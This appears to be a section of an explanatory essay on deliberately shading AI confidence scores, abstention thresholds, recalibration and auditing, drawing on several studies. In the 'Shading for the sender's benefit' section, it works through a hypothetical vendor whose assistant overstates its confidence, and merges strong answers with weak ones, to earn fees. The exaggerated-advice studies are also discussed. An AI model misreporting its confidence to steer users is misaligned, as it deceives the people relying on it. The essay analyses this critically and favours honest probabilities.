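*Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) provides the best experimental case for shading. Participants answered 32 two-choice questions by moving a pointer on a scale, then saw advice on the same scale and could move their pointer again. The four tasks were dating paintings, recognising cities in photos, detecting sarcasm and guessing people's incomes from census data. The advice was the average of earlier participants' answers, which stood in for an AI. It was roughly calibrated and right about 80% of the time, compared with 64% to 73% for people on their own. Even so, participants changed their answers only about half the time.

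The researchers trained a model to predict how people would respond to advice, and used it to find the most helpful way to exaggerate:

log-odds of shown confidence = α × log-odds of real confidence + β.

The number β sets the minimum confidence the advice can show, which is 73% when β = 1. In new experiments with 50 American participants per task, exaggerated advice improved accuracy on nearly all tasks. The researchers then reused the exaggeration with 100 people in Britain, where accuracy was 8.5 points higher for paintings and 1.7 points higher for cities than with honest advice.

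The benefit of exaggerating confidence depends on the advice being more accurate than the person. In the researchers' simulations, exaggeration raised accuracy by 3.1 points when the advice was right 85% of the time but by only 0.7 points when it was right 75% of the time. That may explain why overconfidence made advice less useful in the earlier experiment with photos of New York, Chicago and San Francisco, where the AI was right only 70% of the time.

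Vodrahalli and colleagues say their method can mislead users and is not ready for practical use. They also assume that users do not adapt, and their participants never learned which answers were right. When people judging coloured dots got immediate feedback, they learned within 50 trials to correct for an overconfident AI. If users adapt in this way, exaggerating the system's confidence would lose most of its effect. Showing people how often they and the system have each been right might be a safer way to get them to follow good advice.

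### Bakers and weather forecasters

Economists have long known that a forecaster with unequal losses should bias a forecast on purpose. In 1969 the economist Clive Granger suggested adding a constant to the forecast when errors in one direction cost more than errors in the other. If costs rise in proportion to the size of the error, the best forecast is the value that the outcome will stay below with probability

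cost of forecasting too low / (cost of forecasting too low + cost of forecasting too high).

A baker who loses 3 for every loaf she could have sold but didn't bake, and 1 for every loaf left over, should bake enough to meet demand on 75% of days. If demand follows a bell curve with an average of 100 loaves and a standard deviation of 20, she should bake about 113. *Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss* adds that the right bias generally changes over time. If the standard deviation doubled before a holiday, the baker should bake about 127, so a constant margin of 13 would be too small.

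This argument for shading is weaker than it first appears. A single number such as 113 is a decision about how much to bake, so it has to reflect the baker's costs, whereas a probability leaves that decision open. If the baker passes 113 to her flour supplier as a forecast of demand, he may add his own safety margin on top of hers. He can learn to subtract her margin, but only if it stays the same. She could avoid the problem by giving him the whole range of likely demand.

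Rain forecasts are a popular example of deliberately shaded probabilities. People complain more about unexpected rain than about unexpected sunshine, so a forecaster has a reason to overstate the chance of rain, a habit known as "wet bias". *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008) compared 14 months of forecasts with the weather at 42 places in the United States. When The Weather Channel gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day, it rained only 5.5% of the time. Same-day forecasts from 40% to 90% were well calibrated.

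The bias is real but may not have been deliberate. Bickel and Kim suggest the forecasters' software was partly responsible. Forecasters changed the description of the weather, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", rather than the probability itself, and a program adjusted the numbers to match. The program seems to have treated all probabilities that counted as dry, up to 29%, as nearly the same.

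Whatever the cause, the harm depended on the user's threshold, as calibration decision loss implies. Someone who took an umbrella only when the forecast chance of rain was above 50% lost nothing, but someone who would paint a fence only when it was below 10% would have put the job off on many days that were almost certain to stay dry.

A correction learned from summer rain forecasts would have been too large in winter, even though weather should be an easy case for learning because everyone finds out the same day whether it rained. Same-day forecasts were too high by an average of 8.6 points from April to September and 2.9 points from October to March.

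### Shading for the sender's benefit

A developer may also shade probabilities to serve its own interests. Feng and Tang (2025), in *Persuasive Calibration*, study a sender who supplies probabilities to a user who acts on them. The sender may want the user to act differently than the user would with full information. The user trusts these probabilities as long as their average calibration error stays within a fixed limit.

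If the sender cares only about what the user does, its best distortion is to understate low probabilities, report moderate ones accurately and overstate high ones. A system that distorted its confidence in its own answers this way would make weak answers look worse than they are and strong ones look nearly certain.

In a simpler example, a vendor earns a fee each time a company acts on its assistant's answer, and the company uses the 75% payroll rule. The vendor reports 76% for answers that have a 70% chance of being right, so the company acts on them and the vendor earns its fee. The company loses the equivalent of 0.2 of a handover per answer on average. Each of these reports is 6 points too high, so if the limit on average error is 3 points, the vendor can do this with half of all answers, provided it reports the rest accurately.

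Calibration alone doesn't rule out such tricks, because the vendor can merge strong answers with weak ones. Suppose 200 answers each have a 70% chance of being right and another 100 each have an 88% chance. If the vendor reports 76% for all 300, that figure is perfectly calibrated, but the company still wastes 0.2 on each of the 200 weaker answers.

Feng and Tang found that users can sometimes do better when the sender is allowed to miscalibrate slightly than when it must be perfectly calibrated. This may be because a sender who can distort the numbers has less need to hide the difference between strong and weak answers by merging them. Feng and Tang also note that too much miscalibration may end users' trust.

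Users can learn to correct for large distortions in a system's stated confidence more easily than small ones. A company would need to check roughly 230 answers marked 76% to notice that only 70% of such answers are right, and a small firm might never collect that many outcomes.

Shading is easiest to defend when a system has one known user who ignores advice that is better than their own judgement and rarely finds out which answer was right. Few AI products are like that, so it is usually better to show the honest probability and give the recommendation separately, for instance "80% likely to be right; your company's rule is to check with the payroll office."

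### Can a model apply the threshold itself?

Moving the threshold works only if the system applies it. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told ten models from 2025 that they would gain 1 point for a right answer, get nothing for abstaining and lose points for a wrong answer. As the penalty rose from 0.1 to 100 points, the best threshold for answering rose from 9% to 99%, but the models hardly changed how often they abstained or how confident they said they were. Also instructing them to use their confidence in deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

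The researchers then applied the threshold themselves, using each model's stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set of questions, this improved all ten models' scores at penalties of 10 or more. On a scale that makes different penalties comparable, GPT-5-nano's score rose from −0.688 to −0.004. But every score stayed below zero, the score a model would get by never answering. An external threshold makes a model act on its stated confidence but cannot make that confidence accurate.

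Some stated confidence contains almost no information. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) examined several kinds of confidence signal and found that reported confidence reflected whether a model chose to answer more than whether it was right. In one test, Gemma 4 31B gave a confidence of 100% in 292 of 296 responses, so no threshold could have separated its right answers from its wrong ones.

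DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju had more success with instructions. They told two models that a wrong action cost four times as much as escalating, which makes 75% confidence the right threshold for acting. They also varied how much the models reasoned before deciding. The table shows how often each model chose correctly between acting and escalating.

| Instructions | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
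| Neither change | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Reasoning alone did not help Qwen, because it improved the model's predictions but also made it escalate less. When the costs were also stated, Qwen could work out when escalating was worthwhile.

The prompt gave these models an advantage over those in the penalty test by telling them how accurate a simple prediction rule was for similar cases. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju confirmed how much this mattered by training Qwen on worked examples that took the accuracy from the prompt, multiplied the error rate by the cost ratio and compared the result with the cost of escalating. Qwen then chose correctly almost 100% of the time, even on film recommendations, which were not in its training.

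Without the accuracy figure, the model made the right choice about 84% of the time in the two kinds of case tested. Its arithmetic was still correct, but it made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%, that tended to be too high. This seldom changed the decision at very high or low cost ratios, but at a ratio of 4 the model made the right choice only 48% to 68% of the time. The training had taught it to use a threshold but not to estimate its own chance of being right.

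### Training a model to abstain

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) tested two ways to improve that judgement in Qwen3-14B. The first was reinforcement learning with a reward for right answers, a penalty for wrong ones and zero for abstaining. The second left the model's answers unchanged and trained a separate selector, a modified copy of the model, to estimate whether each answer was right. The selector learned from 8,000 answers to trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset.

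On new TriviaQA questions, at thresholds of 65% and 85%, the selector released answers to an average of 30.9% of questions, up from 20.2% with the original model's calibrated confidence. The share of released answers that were wrong fell from 23.0% to 14.5%. The selector therefore reduced both needless abstentions and wrong answers. At the 85% threshold, filtering by the original model's confidence had released only two answers out of 2,000.

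The improvement did not fully transfer to NQ-Open, a different set of questions. The selector did better there than the original filter on average, but still worse than always abstaining. At the 85% threshold, about 89% of its released answers were right on TriviaQA but only 66% on NQ-Open. The results for reinforcement learning were inconclusive because they varied between repeated training runs.

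Some of the apparent errors were correct answers that the automatic grader rejected because they didn't match its list. When a person reviewed 150 responses with help from ChatGPT, 40 of the 62 that the grader had marked wrong were right. The researchers had not chosen the sample to represent all responses, and correcting those labels barely changed the TriviaQA result. But a grader like this could make a system look overconfident when it isn't, and training on its labels could then make the system underconfident.

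### Recalibrating at the threshold that matters

A company that acts on a single threshold needs accurate probabilities mainly near that threshold. *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* (Mishra, McClelland and colleagues, 2021) proves a version of this for medical risk models that rank patients correctly. Among recalibrations that keep the same ranking, a model has the highest net benefit if and only if it is calibrated at the treatment threshold.

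The usual method fits two numbers, a and b, to all the data:

log-odds of corrected risk = a + b × log-odds of original risk.

Because the correction is fitted to all patients, errors far from the threshold can make it less accurate near the threshold. Mishra and colleagues propose two alternatives. The first gives more weight to patients whose risk is near the threshold. The second limits the choice to corrections whose net benefit is close to the highest achievable, then uses the one that fits the data best.

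In a simulation with 5,000 patients, the original model underestimated risk near the threshold and overestimated it elsewhere. Its net benefit was 0.430, on a scale where a perfect model scores 1. The usual correction raised that to 0.455, and the two new methods to 0.503 and 0.504. With only 500 patients, the weighted method did no better than the usual one.

The researchers also tried the methods on a real model used to guide statin prescriptions, with a threshold of 7.5%. For a group of 538 Black men, the model predicted an average ten-year risk of 12.5%, but only 7.1% developed cardiovascular disease. The original model's net benefit was 0.175. After allowing for overfitting, net benefit was 0.165 with the usual correction, 0.295 with the weighted method and 0.211 with the other new method. These results were too uncertain to show which method was best.

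If a developer corrects the payroll assistant's confidence only near 75%, its confidence at other levels may become less accurate, which would mislead a company with a threshold of 60% or 90%. A developer with many customers should therefore use the corrected confidence to make the decision but not show it to users as the system's confidence.

### Checking the cases a system did not handle

All these corrections require data on whether the system's answers are correct. For questions that its assistant hands over, a company can collect this data by having the assistant draft answers to a random sample and checking the drafts.

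If 85 of 100 drafts are right, the assistant's true accuracy on such questions is probably between 78% and 92%. That whole range is above the 75% threshold, so the company should let it answer them. If the true accuracy were 77%, the company would need about 1,700 drafts to be equally sure it was above 75%, but it would gain little because each needless handover would waste only 0.08.

The sample has to be random within each confidence level. If staff pick the handovers that look needless, the assistant will seem more underconfident than it is. The company should still check more questions just below the threshold than far below it, since a small correction would affect only those near it.

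Auditors usually err on the side of caution. If they mark one in ten right answers as wrong, an assistant that is 85% accurate appears to be only 76.5% accurate, which is barely enough to justify letting it answer. A second person should therefore review a sample of the drafts marked wrong.

Developers can audit refusals in the same way by having reviewers judge whether each request was legitimate and whether a privately generated answer would have been safe and useful. For actions such as deleting files, the agent can record what it would have done without doing it. That record won't reveal every consequence, so the company may also want to let the agent act on a few randomly chosen cases, but only where someone can undo the action.
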